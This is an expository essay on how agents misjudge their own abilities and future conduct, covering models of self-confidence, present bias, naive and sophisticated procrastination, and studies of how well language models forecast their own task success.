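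Members of a team face a similar problem at a single moment. In a card game that Jamroga and Ågotnes describe, two robots share a deck of one ace, one king and one queen. Each robot receives a card and sees only its own, and they win together if the first robot's card beats the second's. The first robot can swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, the second can change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace. Suppose the first robot has the ace and the second has the queen. Each can work out from its own card that they win if neither changes anything. But as far as the first robot knows, its partner might hold the king, and a partner with the king would have to consider that the first robot might hold the queen and need to swap. So both robots know that changing nothing works, but they don't have common knowledge of it.

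Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single kind of group knowledge fits every case. A group that can talk beforehand only has to pool its information. A group that has to coordinate while acting would ideally have common knowledge of the plan. If one member gives orders, only that member has to know that the plan works. A single agent can often give orders to its later self by leaving instructions.

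In one respect, agents in these logics know themselves too well. Naumov and Tao show that an agent always knows whether it knows how to do something. Know-how requires a strategy that works in every state the agent can't tell apart from the current one, so the agent has know-how in all of those states or in none. An agent in this logic can lack a strategy, but it can't mistakenly believe that it has one or overlook one that it has.

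### A capable agent that never tries

A person can know exactly which steps a task takes and still misjudge how likely she is to bring them off. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), built a model of people who are unsure of their ability in this sense. An agent decides whether to make an effort that costs *c* now. If it does, it succeeds with probability θ, which is its ability, and receives *V* later. The agent doesn't know θ, so it uses its average estimate, *m*. A factor δ discounts later benefits in the ordinary way, and a second factor β, which is below 1 for an agent with present bias, shrinks them further. The agent makes the effort only if βδ*mV* is more than *c*, or in other words if

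*m* > *c*/(βδ*V*).

Take *c* = 4 and *V* = 10, as in the example of the unwritten report, and set β and δ to 1 for now. The threshold is again 0.4. Suppose the effort is an application for a small grant that is offered every month. Skilled applicants win 80 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 10 per cent. The agent is skilled but thinks there is only a 2/7 chance that it is. Its estimate of its ability is therefore 2/7 × 0.8 + 5/7 × 0.1 = 0.3. It expects to lose 1 by applying, so it doesn't apply, although it would have gained 4 on average.

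A month later, the agent has learned nothing new about itself, so its estimate is still 0.3 and it again doesn't apply for a grant. Because it doesn't apply, it can't get the single win that would raise its estimate to about 0.63 and lead it to keep applying.

Bayesian updating doesn't help, since there is no evidence to update on. Planning ahead might help, because applying also gives the agent information, and after a win it could apply again with a higher estimate of its chances. With two rounds left, this reduces the expected loss from applying in the first from 1 to 0.3, which still isn't enough to make applying worthwhile. With three rounds left, applying in the first has an expected value of about +0.4. So an agent that expects many more rounds, and can do this calculation, should try. Agents stay trapped if they judge each attempt by itself, have few chances left, or start with a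 much lower estimate.

Present bias widens the trap. If β is 2/3, the threshold for making the effort rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An earlier self, for whom cost and benefit both lie in the future, still wants the effort made whenever *m* is above 0.4, so between 0.4 and 0.6 it wants an effort that the later self won't make. This gives the earlier self a reason to protect the later one's confidence, even from accurate information.

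For example, suppose the agent's ability is 0.8 with probability 0.6, 0.5 with probability 0.3, and 0.2 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.65, so if the agent learns nothing more, it will try, and the earlier self values this at 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. Suppose instead that the agent could take a test that reveals its ability. If the result is 0.2, it rightly gives up and avoids an expected loss of 2. If the result is 0.5, it also gives up, although the earlier self values trying at 1. On average, the test avoids a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 but forgoes a gain of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the earlier self would rather not know.

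Bénabou and Tirole use this reasoning to explain why, in experiments, people with fragile self-confidence have chosen to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test. The choice makes sense if they want to avoid learning about their ability from a bad score. Their model also implies that if one person prefers not to learn her ability in order to stay motivated, so does anyone with more initial confidence, because they have more confidence to lose. Forgetting bad news also protects confidence, but it works less well for an agent that knows its own habits, because an agent that knows it forgets every failure can't treat the absence of remembered failures as evidence of ability.

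### Taking on too much

Now suppose an *unskilled* agent puts its chance of winning the grant at 0.5. It applies, expecting to gain 1, but on average it loses 3. The application fails nine times out of ten, and after a failure the agent lowers its estimate to 0.26 and stops applying. Its overconfidence thus produces evidence that could correct it, usually after one application. The skilled agent with too little confidence doesn't apply, so it gets no such evidence and can go on losing 4 a month indefinitely.

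That comparison holds only if failures have minor consequences and the agent learns from them. The robber who is overconfident about a code gets no second attempt. People also don't always stop when they should. Bénabou and Tirole cite a review by Leary and Downs, according to which people with high self-esteem persevere better after a setback but sometimes keep working at insoluble tasks.

Errors in this direction also seem common when people choose between tasks. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 307 people chose between a simpler and a more complex task. The study used a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of success at both tasks, and from that, which task had the higher expected payoff for them. People who chose the task with the lower expected payoff tended to choose the more complex one.

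High confidence can also reduce effort. Bénabou and Tirole's basic model treats ability and effort as complements, so effort achieves more for people with more ability. But in a pass-or-fail exam, a student who is sure of her ability may decide she doesn't need to study. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this is why some people play down their past successes before a test, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism.

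### The leap

In the grant example, the agent's confidence affects whether it applies but not how good its application is. The person at the edge of the chasm, by contrast, can make the jump only if she believes that she can. This example comes from the philosopher and psychologist William James, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote at the head of their paper: "Have faith that you can successfully make it, and your feet are nerved".

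Suppose an agent is deciding whether to jump across a gap. Getting across has a value of 10, falling has a value of −20, and staying put has a value of 0, so jumping is worthwhile only if her chance of success is above 2/3. A confident jumper succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a doubtful one 20 per cent. If she thinks her chance is 0.2, she is right and should stay where she is, but she would also be right if she thought it was 0.9, and jumping would then have an expected value of 7. No amount of evidence about her physical ability can settle which to believe, because her chance of success depends on the belief she adopts.

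But it doesn't follow that she should believe whatever would be useful. Suppose that confidence raises her chance only from 0.2 to 0.5. If she has talked herself into believing that it is 0.9, she will jump and lose 5 on average, even though confidence improved her chance. James's advice is good when belief raises the chance of success past the point where trying is worthwhile, and bad when belief persuades her to jump without raising the chance that far. Someone deciding whether to jump may find it hard to know which case she is in, especially as she can't test the effect of confidence without gaining some.

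### When low confidence is correct

Low confidence is often an accurate judgement of poor prospects rather than a problem to fix. *Low Expectancy is Not a Confidence Problem*, a post that criticises a popular guide to beating procrastination, argues that many people who expect to fail lack the skills, knowledge or resources to succeed. Others are working on problems where feedback is so slow that they can't tell whether their efforts are helping. Raising their confidence changes none of this and may leave them worse off, because after a few failures they stop trusting their confidence even when it is justified.

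The grant example supports much of this objection. Suppose seven potential applicants, two skilled and five unskilled, all estimate their ability at 0.3, which is right for the group as a whole but wrong for each of them. If nobody applies, the two skilled ones miss an expected gain of 4 each, or 8 in total, while the five unskilled ones avoid an expected loss of 3 each, or 15 in total. For a single round, someone who knows only that she is one of the seven is therefore right not to apply.

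Usually the only way to find out whether an agent has underrated itself is to get it to try. When a trial takes few resources, it is a better remedy than encouragement, because it helps the skilled and does little harm to the rest. One reply to the post argues that beginners should consider what they might learn as well as their chance of success. Its example is a start-up that may have only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding but an 80 per cent chance of teaching its founder something useful.

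### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Researchers can ask a software agent whether it will succeed at a task, then run the task whatever it predicts. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly. More recent studies test such predictions on tasks that take many steps.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score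 0.5.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the attempt | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too optimistic. If anything, seeing the finished work seems to have made them worse at telling good attempts from bad ones, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is. Asking the forecaster to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

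Claude made the opposite error later in the attempts, when it became underconfident. Its average forecast fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, below its true success rate of 27 per cent. The forecast fell by 46 points on attempts that went on to succeed and by 38 on those that failed. The agents in this experiment couldn't quit, but a rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped sharply would have ended many of the attempts that succeeded.

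Forecasts made during a task can also look better informed than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined a small model doing simulated household tasks. In a trial of 64 tasks, the model's forecasts across all steps scored 0.78 on the same measure of separation, but before its first action it gave every task exactly a 50 per cent chance of success. Because successful and failed attempts differ in length, a forecaster can score well by lowering its forecast at every step, even if its forecasts reflect nothing about its own ability.

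Weaker models may be worse at predicting whether they will succeed at a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The larger model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On harder tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

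These errors may not be specific to self-assessment. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge their own and each other's solutions, GPT rated its own 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own, and the judgments were overconfident for every combination of judge and solver. At least part of the problem is that the models are bad at judging whether a program works, whoever wrote it.

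The clearest evidence of how such errors affect an agent's choices comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each to solve a short programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and a model that declined got nothing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. They ran 512 such series, and the model could see its earlier decisions and results throughout.

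Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing about half of the tasks it had attempted. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. It had become only slightly less confident, but because it was averse to risk, this made it turn down many more of the tasks it rated lowest.

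Barkan and colleagues also found that the models mostly chose sensibly given their own forecasts, which suggests that the losses came from the forecasts. A more direct test would be to tell a model its true chance of success on each task and see whether its profit rose.

Each model in this experiment saw results only for the contracts it accepted. None of the models was pessimistic on average, so the experiment doesn't show what a pessimistic one would do. But a model that started declining every contract would have received no further results, so, like the grant applicant, it could not have discovered its mistake.

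## Mispredicting one's own future conduct

People who know exactly what they are able to do can still be wrong about what they will do. Asked in February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours of it on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people would put the job off. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin use this example to ask what difference it makes whether people foresee their change of mind.

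### Present bias and beliefs about it

The usual model has the same two discount factors, β and δ, as Bénabou and Tirole's model of confidence. If *u*₀ is what the agent gains or loses today, *u*₁ what it gains or loses tomorrow, and so on, then today it values the whole sequence at

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Each day of delay multiplies a payoff by δ, while β multiplies every future payoff only once, however long the delay. Present bias means that β is below 1.

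If β = 0.8 and δ = 1, both dates are still in the future in February, so the seven hours count as 5.6 and the eight as 6.4, and the agent prefers 1 April. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so it prefers to wait. An agent with β = 1 would never switch like this, whatever its δ, because it always compares the two dates in the same way.

The agent feels today's bias directly, but it can be wrong about how biased it will be later. Economists write β̂ for the value of β that it expects its later selves to have:

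- A naive agent has β̂ = 1. It believes its later selves will have no present bias.
- A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, so it predicts their bias correctly.
- A partially naive agent has β̂ between β and 1. It expects some bias, but too little.

Whether naive or sophisticated, the agent predicts what its later selves would do if their bias were β̂, then chooses what looks best given its own β. The two kinds of agent can have exactly the same preferences, so sophistication is a kind of self-knowledge rather than self-control.

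The economist Robert Strotz studied agents whose preferences change over time in the 1950s. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic discounting formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s. In 1991 George Akerlof argued that naive forecasts caused severe procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated agents in 1999, and added partially naive ones in *Choice and Procrastination*, which they circulated in 2000 and published in 2001.

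### Three days to write a report

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, adapt one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples. Suppose an agent has to write a report on Thursday, Friday or Saturday. The report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. The agent has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so it counts all future effort at half its true value. Here we instead double today's effort and leave later effort at its true value, which gives the same ranking.

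On Thursday, writing immediately feels like a burden of 2 to the naive agent, and writing on Friday looks like 1.5. The agent waits because it expects its Friday self to be unbiased and to prefer writing that day, at 1.5, to writing on Saturday, at 2.25. On Friday, writing feels like 3 and Saturday still looks like 2.25, so the agent waits again. It writes on Saturday, although on Thursday that looked worse than writing immediately.

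The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that if it waits until Friday, it will put the report off again, because writing it then would feel like 3 units of effort and waiting would feel like 2.25. Its real choice on Thursday is therefore between 2.25 units later and writing now, which feels like 2. It writes the report on Thursday, which actually takes 1 unit of effort.

The difference between the two agents is due to the forecast, but the forecast would do no harm without the bias. This table shows what happens on Thursday for each combination of the two:

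| | Expects to write on Friday if it waits | Expects to wait until Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| **No present bias** | 1 against 1.5: writes | 1 against 2.25: writes |
| **Today's effort counts double** | 2 against 1.5: waits | 2 against 2.25: writes |

An agent puts off the report on Thursday only if it has the bias and fails to foresee it. If the naive agent had known how it would act on Friday, it would have written the report at once, so its self-ignorance made a difference by the test in the first section.

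On Friday, the naive agent delays only because of the bias. One day is left, and its forecast that it will write on Saturday is correct. A sophisticated agent in the same position would also wait, so self-knowledge would have made no difference if the task had been available only on Friday and Saturday.

The agent's forecast on Thursday doesn't have to be exact. Its Friday self would write if its bias multiplied that day's effort by less than 1.5, since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. An agent that puts its bias at 1.4 therefore expects to write on Friday and waits, while one that puts it at 1.6 expects to delay again and writes on Thursday, although both underestimate a bias of 2.

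### How much of the bias an agent has to foresee

When an agent can put a task off many times, a small bias can have large effects. Akerlof's example was a package he had to send. Every day he resolved to send it the next day, and months passed before a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model this with a fixed effort for sending the package and a small loss for each day of delay.

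Suppose the effort of sending the package counts as a loss of 10, each day up to and including the day it is sent adds a loss of 1, and the agent must send it within 30 days. Sending it on day 1 gives a total loss of 11. The agent's bias makes today's effort feel 25 per cent larger, which adds 2.5 to the perceived loss from sending the package today and outweighs the loss of 1 from waiting a day. Each day, a naive agent expects to send the package the next day, so it waits until day 30, for a total loss of 40.

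A sophisticated agent with the same bias would accept a delay of two days, which costs 2, but not a delay of three. It reasons backwards from day 30, when it would have to send the package. It would wait on days 29 and 28 but not on day 27, when waiting would mean a three-day delay. By the same reasoning, it would send the package on day 24, day 21 and so on back to day 3. On day 1 it therefore expects a delay of only two days, so it waits and sends the package on day 3, at a cost of 13.

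Now suppose a partially naive agent estimates its bias at 15 per cent. It thinks its later selves would accept a delay of one day but not two, so it expects to send the package on the next even-numbered day. But on day 2 it finds waiting until day 4 acceptable, and on day 4 it finds the same about day 6. It finally sends the package on day 30, paying 40, just like the naive agent, although it foresaw more than half of its bias. If it had estimated its bias at more than 20 per cent, it would have sent the package on day 3.

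O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this in *Choice and Procrastination*. For any set of tasks, an agent that is close enough to sophisticated doesn't procrastinate. But any error in the agent's forecast, however small, causes endless delay on some tasks. For example, if each day without the package cost 2.45, an agent that put its bias at 24 per cent instead of 25 would wait until day 30. Each day it would expect to send the package the next day, because it would think its later selves would accept a delay only if it cost less than 2.4.

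This result assumes that an agent never learns from its failed forecasts, an assumption the next section examines. O'Donoghue and Rabin also assume that their partially naive agent is certain of its mistaken β̂ and expects its later selves to share it, which they call "complete naivete about her naivete".

### Walking a task graph

Most tasks involve more than choosing when to do one thing. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are the steps between them, each with a cost. At every stage, a naive agent evaluates each route to the goal by adding the full cost of the next step to β times the total cost of the later steps. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest sum, then recalculates at the next stage.

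In their first example β is 1/2 and there are three routes:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Total as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *a* and *b* | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through *c* and *d* | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through *c* and *e* | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent goes to *c*, intending to continue through *d*. At *c*, the rest of that route looks like 8 + 4 = 12, while going through *e* looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so it goes through *e*. Its full route totals 26, compared with 20 for the best route.

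The naive agent was wrong about which way it would go from *c*, but this made no difference, because a sophisticated agent would have acted the same way. The sophisticated agent would have known at the start that going to *c* meant going through *e*, and that route still looked like 17, which is less than 18.

Over many steps, though, naive agents can do far worse than sophisticated ones. In the report example, the effort required rose by half each day. If the deadline is ten days after Thursday instead of two, a naive agent still waits every day, because effort feels twice as large as it is when it must be made today, while waiting until tomorrow makes it only one and a half times as large. The agent eventually spends 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, units of effort on something it could have done for 1. Kleinberg and Oren show that the ratio between the effort a naive agent spends and the least effort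 possible can grow exponentially with the number of stages.

They also prove that the ratio can grow exponentially only if the graph contains a large version of the report example, in which several neighbouring stages may take the place of one. Such a graph has a long chain of stages, each with its own way to the goal, so the agent can keep moving along the chain instead of finishing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however long the task is. With β = 1/2, that is at most double. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the bound holds at every later stage. If the agent now takes the first step of the best route, its later costs will total at most double the lowest remaining cost. Its bias also doubles the apparent cost of the first step, so this option appears to cost at most double what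 the best route costs. The agent chooses the option that appears to cost least, so its choice appears to cost no more than that. The actual cost can't exceed the apparent cost, because the agent correctly forecasts its later behavior and its bias only exaggerates today's cost.

The last step fails for a naive agent, whose options often turn out to take more effort than they appeared to. It also fails for an agent that underestimates its bias even slightly, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that such an agent's effort can grow exponentially too. An agent that overestimates its bias is much safer. If it thinks today's effort counts triple when it really counts double, its total effort is at most three times the minimum. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

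### Quitting halfway

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. If it can quit, it may complete the first part of a task and never collect the reward. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) gives the example of people who join a golf club but never play.

In Kleinberg and Oren's simplest case, a project has two steps costing 1 and 4 and a reward of 7, and the agent halves future costs and rewards (β = 1/2). At the start it sees a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so it takes the first step. The second step then costs the full 4, while the reward still looks like 3.5, so the agent quits. It has lost 1 on a project that would have earned it a net 2.

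A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't start. Agents that correctly predict their own conduct never abandon a task partway. But here self-knowledge only prevents the wasted first step. The agent still doesn't get the reward, because its bias would keep it from finishing.

In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student passes a three-week course only if she can predict her own conduct. She has to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing is worth 16, and β is again 1/2. A student who mispredicts her conduct does neither project in the first week. In the second, the effort of doing one project now and one later seems to her to be 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both for the last week seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which seems to her to be worth 8,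 and she drops out.

A sophisticated student would know in the second week that leaving both projects until the last week meant dropping out. She would do one project then and the other in the last week, and pass. Unlike the agent in the two-step case, she has a plan that she will still be willing to carry out at each later step, so she only has to recognize that she needs it.

The instructor can get the naive student through by requiring one project by the end of the second week, which removes the option that misled her. For complicated tasks, the right options to remove are hard to find. *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that solves every case quickly. Part of the difficulty is that a naive agent may need to see options it will never take, because it keeps going only as long as it plans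 to take them. Kleinberg and colleagues found a fast method for sophisticated agents, because leaving them a single route is always enough.

### A bias that varies from day to day

An agent with a fixed present bias either writes its report straight away or waits until the last possible day, which seems too extreme. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) instead model an agent that draws a new bias at random each day and naively expects to have none from the next day on.

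An occasional day without bias may not solve the problem. In one of their examples, the effort of doing some homework doubles every day as the student forgets the lecture. Each day he has a one-in-three chance of being unbiased, and otherwise he counts that day's effort triple. He does the homework on the first unbiased day, which on average comes soon, but his expected effort still grows exponentially with the time allowed. Each day the chance that the homework is still undone falls by a third while the effort it would take doubles, so their product rises by a third.

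The same calculation shows that if the cost of finishing grows by some factor each day, the agent waits whenever its bias is above that factor. Let *z* be the largest possible product of a factor and the probability that the bias exceeds it. Gravin and colleagues show that if *z* is below 1, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/(1 − *z*) times the lowest possible cost, however long the task lasts. If *z* is 1, the ratio of these costs grows at most in proportion to the number of days, and if *z* is above 1, it can grow exponentially.

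If the bias is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 3, it averages 2, as in the report example, but *z* is only 1.125. In the worst case, the ratio then grows by about 12.5 per cent with each extra day, whereas with a fixed bias of 2 it can nearly double. If the agent is unbiased half the time and otherwise has a bias that follows the upper half of a bell curve, *z* can be as low as 0.51, and the average ratio then never rises much above 2.

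The ratio also depends on the kind of task. If putting a task off never makes it harder than it was at the beginning, the ratio can't exceed the number of days, whatever the bias.

### A better option that gets nothing done

Having to choose between tasks can also stop a naive agent from doing any of them. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example that can be told as a story about savings. An agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 can move its money to a decent account, which takes no effort and pays 11 a month starting next month. At this δ, a steady monthly income starting next month is worth nine times the monthly amount before β is applied. Moving the money now is therefore worth 0.6 × 99 = 59.4, and moving it next month is worth 0.9 times as much, or 53.5, so the agent moves it now.

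The agent also has a second option: it can spend 40 units of effort finding an excellent account that pays 20 a month. Doing this now is worth 0.6 × 180 − 40 = 68, which is better than the decent account. But doing it next month is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × (180 − 40) = 75.6, because β then discounts the effort as well. So the agent plans to look for the excellent account next month and leaves its money where it is. Next month the values are the same, so it delays again. It never moves the money, although the decent account would have paid 11 a month without any effort.

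The agent chooses the task with the largest long-run benefit, but it decides whether to start today by comparing the effort with what it would lose by waiting one more month. The excellent account takes a lot of effort for each month's gain, so the agent puts it off. The agent doesn't consider the decent account because it is sure that it will soon have something better.

A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would find the excellent account within two months. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in their model, extra options can never make a fully sophisticated agent procrastinate, but for any agent who is even slightly naive, there is always some option that would cause procrastination.

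Higher stakes can have the same effect as extra options. If δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the agent prefers the decent account and moves its money at once. If both accounts' returns double, the agent prefers the excellent one but keeps putting it off. If the returns double again, it looks for the excellent account straight away. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that people may put off planning for retirement partly because it is so important. Someone with $10,000 earning 1 per cent might ignore an easy 6 per cent account for years because she means to look for one that pays 6.2 per cent.

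### When self-knowledge makes things worse

In most of these examples, a sophisticated agent does at least as well as a naive one. But sophistication corrects only the agent's forecast. The agent still chooses according to its biased preferences, and a naive agent's optimism sometimes offsets its bias.

This happens most clearly when the reward comes first. *Doing It Now or Later* gives the example of someone with a coupon for one film over the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. An unbiased person waits for the last one. A naive person with β = 1/2 halves the value of any later film. She passes up the first two because she expects to see the last one, which she values at 6.5. On the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 6.5 later, so she sees that film.

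A sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would give in and see the film worth 8, so on the second she would choose 5 now over 4 later. Today she therefore compares 3 now with 2.5 later, and sees the worst film of the four. Her reasoning is correct at every step, but she would have done better if she had wrongly believed that she could hold out for the last film.

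A sophisticated agent acts sooner than a naive one in the film and report examples because it expects less from its later selves. This helps when the agent ought to act soon and hurts when it ought to wait. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if rewards keep growing over a long series of choices, a sophisticated agent may collect only an exponentially small share of what was available, while a naive agent with β = 1/2 always gets at least half. A sophisticated person could avoid this problem by exchanging her coupon for a ticket to the last film. A later section discusses such commitments.

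O'Donoghue and Rabin found that when the *effort* comes before the reward, sophistication always leaves an agent better off. Their model covered only a single task done once, and the result doesn't hold for longer tasks. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a counterexample, to which I have added numbers. Today's effort again counts double. The agent can start a job today with 10 units of effort, then finish it with 1 unit tomorrow or 1.9 units the day after. Or it can do the whole job tomorrow with 21.8 units.

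The naive agent expects to finish tomorrow if it starts now, so its perceived cost of starting is 20 + 1 = 21. That is less than the 21.8 for leaving the whole job until tomorrow, so it starts. Tomorrow it puts off the last part, which brings its actual total cost to 11.9. The sophisticated agent knows it would put off the last part, so its perceived cost of starting is 20 + 1.9 = 21.9. That is slightly more than 21.8, so it leaves the whole job until tomorrow, at a total cost of 21.8. It correctly foresees and avoids a lapse that would have added 0.9, but its total cost is nearly 10 higher than the naive agent's.

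A larger reward can even stop a sophisticated agent from starting. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the first step of a task costs 3. The agent can then finish at once for 3 more, or wait and finish later for 5. The table shows what each kind of agent gains or loses overall, with today's effort counting double as before:

| Reward | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
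| 9 | Starts, then quits: −3 | Finishes at once: +3 |
| 10 | Finishes later: +2 | Never starts: 0 |
| 11 | Finishes later: +3 | Finishes later: +3 |

When the reward is 9, the sophisticated agent knows that it would quit if it waited, because finishing later would feel like 10 when the time came. After the first step, it therefore finishes at once rather than get nothing. When the reward is 10, the agent could wait without quitting, so it would wait. Waiting raises the total cost, as the agent sees it at the start, from 6 + 3 = 9 to 6 + 5 = 11. This is more than the reward, so it does not start. The naive agent starts because it wrongly expects to finish at once, and it still comes out ahead.

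Naivety can be useful in a team as well. *Procrastination in Teams* (Gans and Landry, 2016) models two people who share a project and would each like the other to do more of the work. In the model, two naive people can complete the project efficiently, provided that they draw different conclusions about themselves and each other when they discover that they are biased. Sophistication can help or hurt the team, depending on who else is in it.

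## Why experience may not correct the error

People who have put things off for decades still plan to start tomorrow, even though repeated failure should teach them that they are biased. The naive agent in the last section has been wrong about the next day 28 times in a row by the time it sends its package on day 30. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure that it will have no present bias from tomorrow on, and that an unbiased agent would still fail to send the package one day in five, because of illness or bad weather, while a biased one would fail every day. Each missed day then multiplies by five the odds that the agent is biased, so after three missed days it should think that it probably is.

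### Putting off the lesson

*Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) models an agent that learns about itself only if it stops to think. The agent has a task that takes effort on the day it is done and brings a benefit the next day. It doesn't know whether its later selves will be biased, and assigns probability *q* to their being unbiased. It can do only one thing a day. It can take stock of its past conduct, which lowers its utility by *m* (possibly zero) and tells it for certain whether it is biased, or it can do nothing. In the simplest version, it can do the task only on a later day, after taking stock. It can't commit itself to any future action, and its belief stays at *q* until it takes stock, however many days go by.

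Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and almost no ordinary discounting has a report to write that takes 4 units of effort and is worth 10. Today, the agent values writing it tomorrow at half of 6, or 3. Suppose also that taking stock takes 0.6 units of effort, that *q* is 0.9, and that the agent would write the day after taking stock, whatever it found out. Taking stock today is then worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the agent waits, it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that tomorrow's self will be unbiased, take stock, and write the day after. The effort of taking stock would come tomorrow, so today it counts as only 0.3, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (3 − 0.3) = 2.43. The agent therefore waits. It faces the same choice with the same belief each day, so it never writes the report, although taking stock and writing would have left it 5.4 better off.

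In general, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be what the task is worth to today's self if the agent does it in one day or in two, and let *D* be the weight today's self gives to tomorrow. Waiting looks better than taking stock if

*q*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *m*(1 − *qD*) > (1 − *q*)*u*₁.

An agent expects to gain by putting off both a task and the effort of learning about its self-control for a day. It also expects some loss from the chance that it is biased and will never do either. Christensen and Murooka's main proposition is that when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, there is an equilibrium in which a biased agent never learns about its self-control and never does the task, even though today's self would rather do both than neither. Under stricter conditions, this is the only possible outcome.

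In the β-δ model, the agent takes stock at once if doing so is free, because *u*₂ is never larger than *u*₁. But Christensen and Murooka show that under some other forms of discounting, an agent can put off taking stock even when it is free. In their example, the agent divides a payoff *t* days away by 1 + *t*/2. If the task takes 60 units of effort and brings slightly more than 90 the next day, doing it today is worth just over 0, doing it tomorrow is worth about 5, and doing it the day after is worth about 6. Today's self therefore wants the task done in two days. If the agent took stock today and turned out to be unbiased, it would do the task tomorrow, which is too soon for today's self. When *q* is above 6/7, the agent puts off taking stock for this reason. If there is a deadline, it takes stock the day before and does the task on the last day, but without a deadline it may never do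 either.

An ambitious plan can also keep someone from pursuing a modest one, as with the two savings accounts in the last section. Christensen and Murooka describe someone who would go to university if she knew she was unbiased, and start an apprenticeship if she knew she was biased. She thinks she is probably unbiased, plans to go to university next year, and ends up doing neither.

These results depend heavily on the agent learning nothing unless it deliberately takes stock. In the model, an unbiased agent would always take stock straight away, so an agent that updated automatically would discover its bias after a single missed day. The results also disappear if the agent can commit itself to taking stock later, for example by booking an appointment with a careers adviser for next month that would be awkward to cancel.

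### When experience does teach

*Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) models an agent that learns automatically from whatever it does. The agent consists of a far-sighted planner and an impulsive doer. Each day the planner either commits the agent to an activity or lets the doer choose. The planner knows that the doer is tempted, but not how strongly.

Suppose a session of exercise is worth 75 and the effort it takes varies evenly between 0 and 100, so exercising is worthwhile three days in four. A strong-willed doer exercises on those days, and leaving the choice open is worth about 28 a day. A weak-willed doer values exercise at only half its worth, so it exercises only when the effort is below 37.5, and leaving the choice open is worth about 21 a day. Binding the agent to exercise every day is worth 25 a day. The planner should therefore leave a strong-willed doer free and bind a weak-willed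 one.

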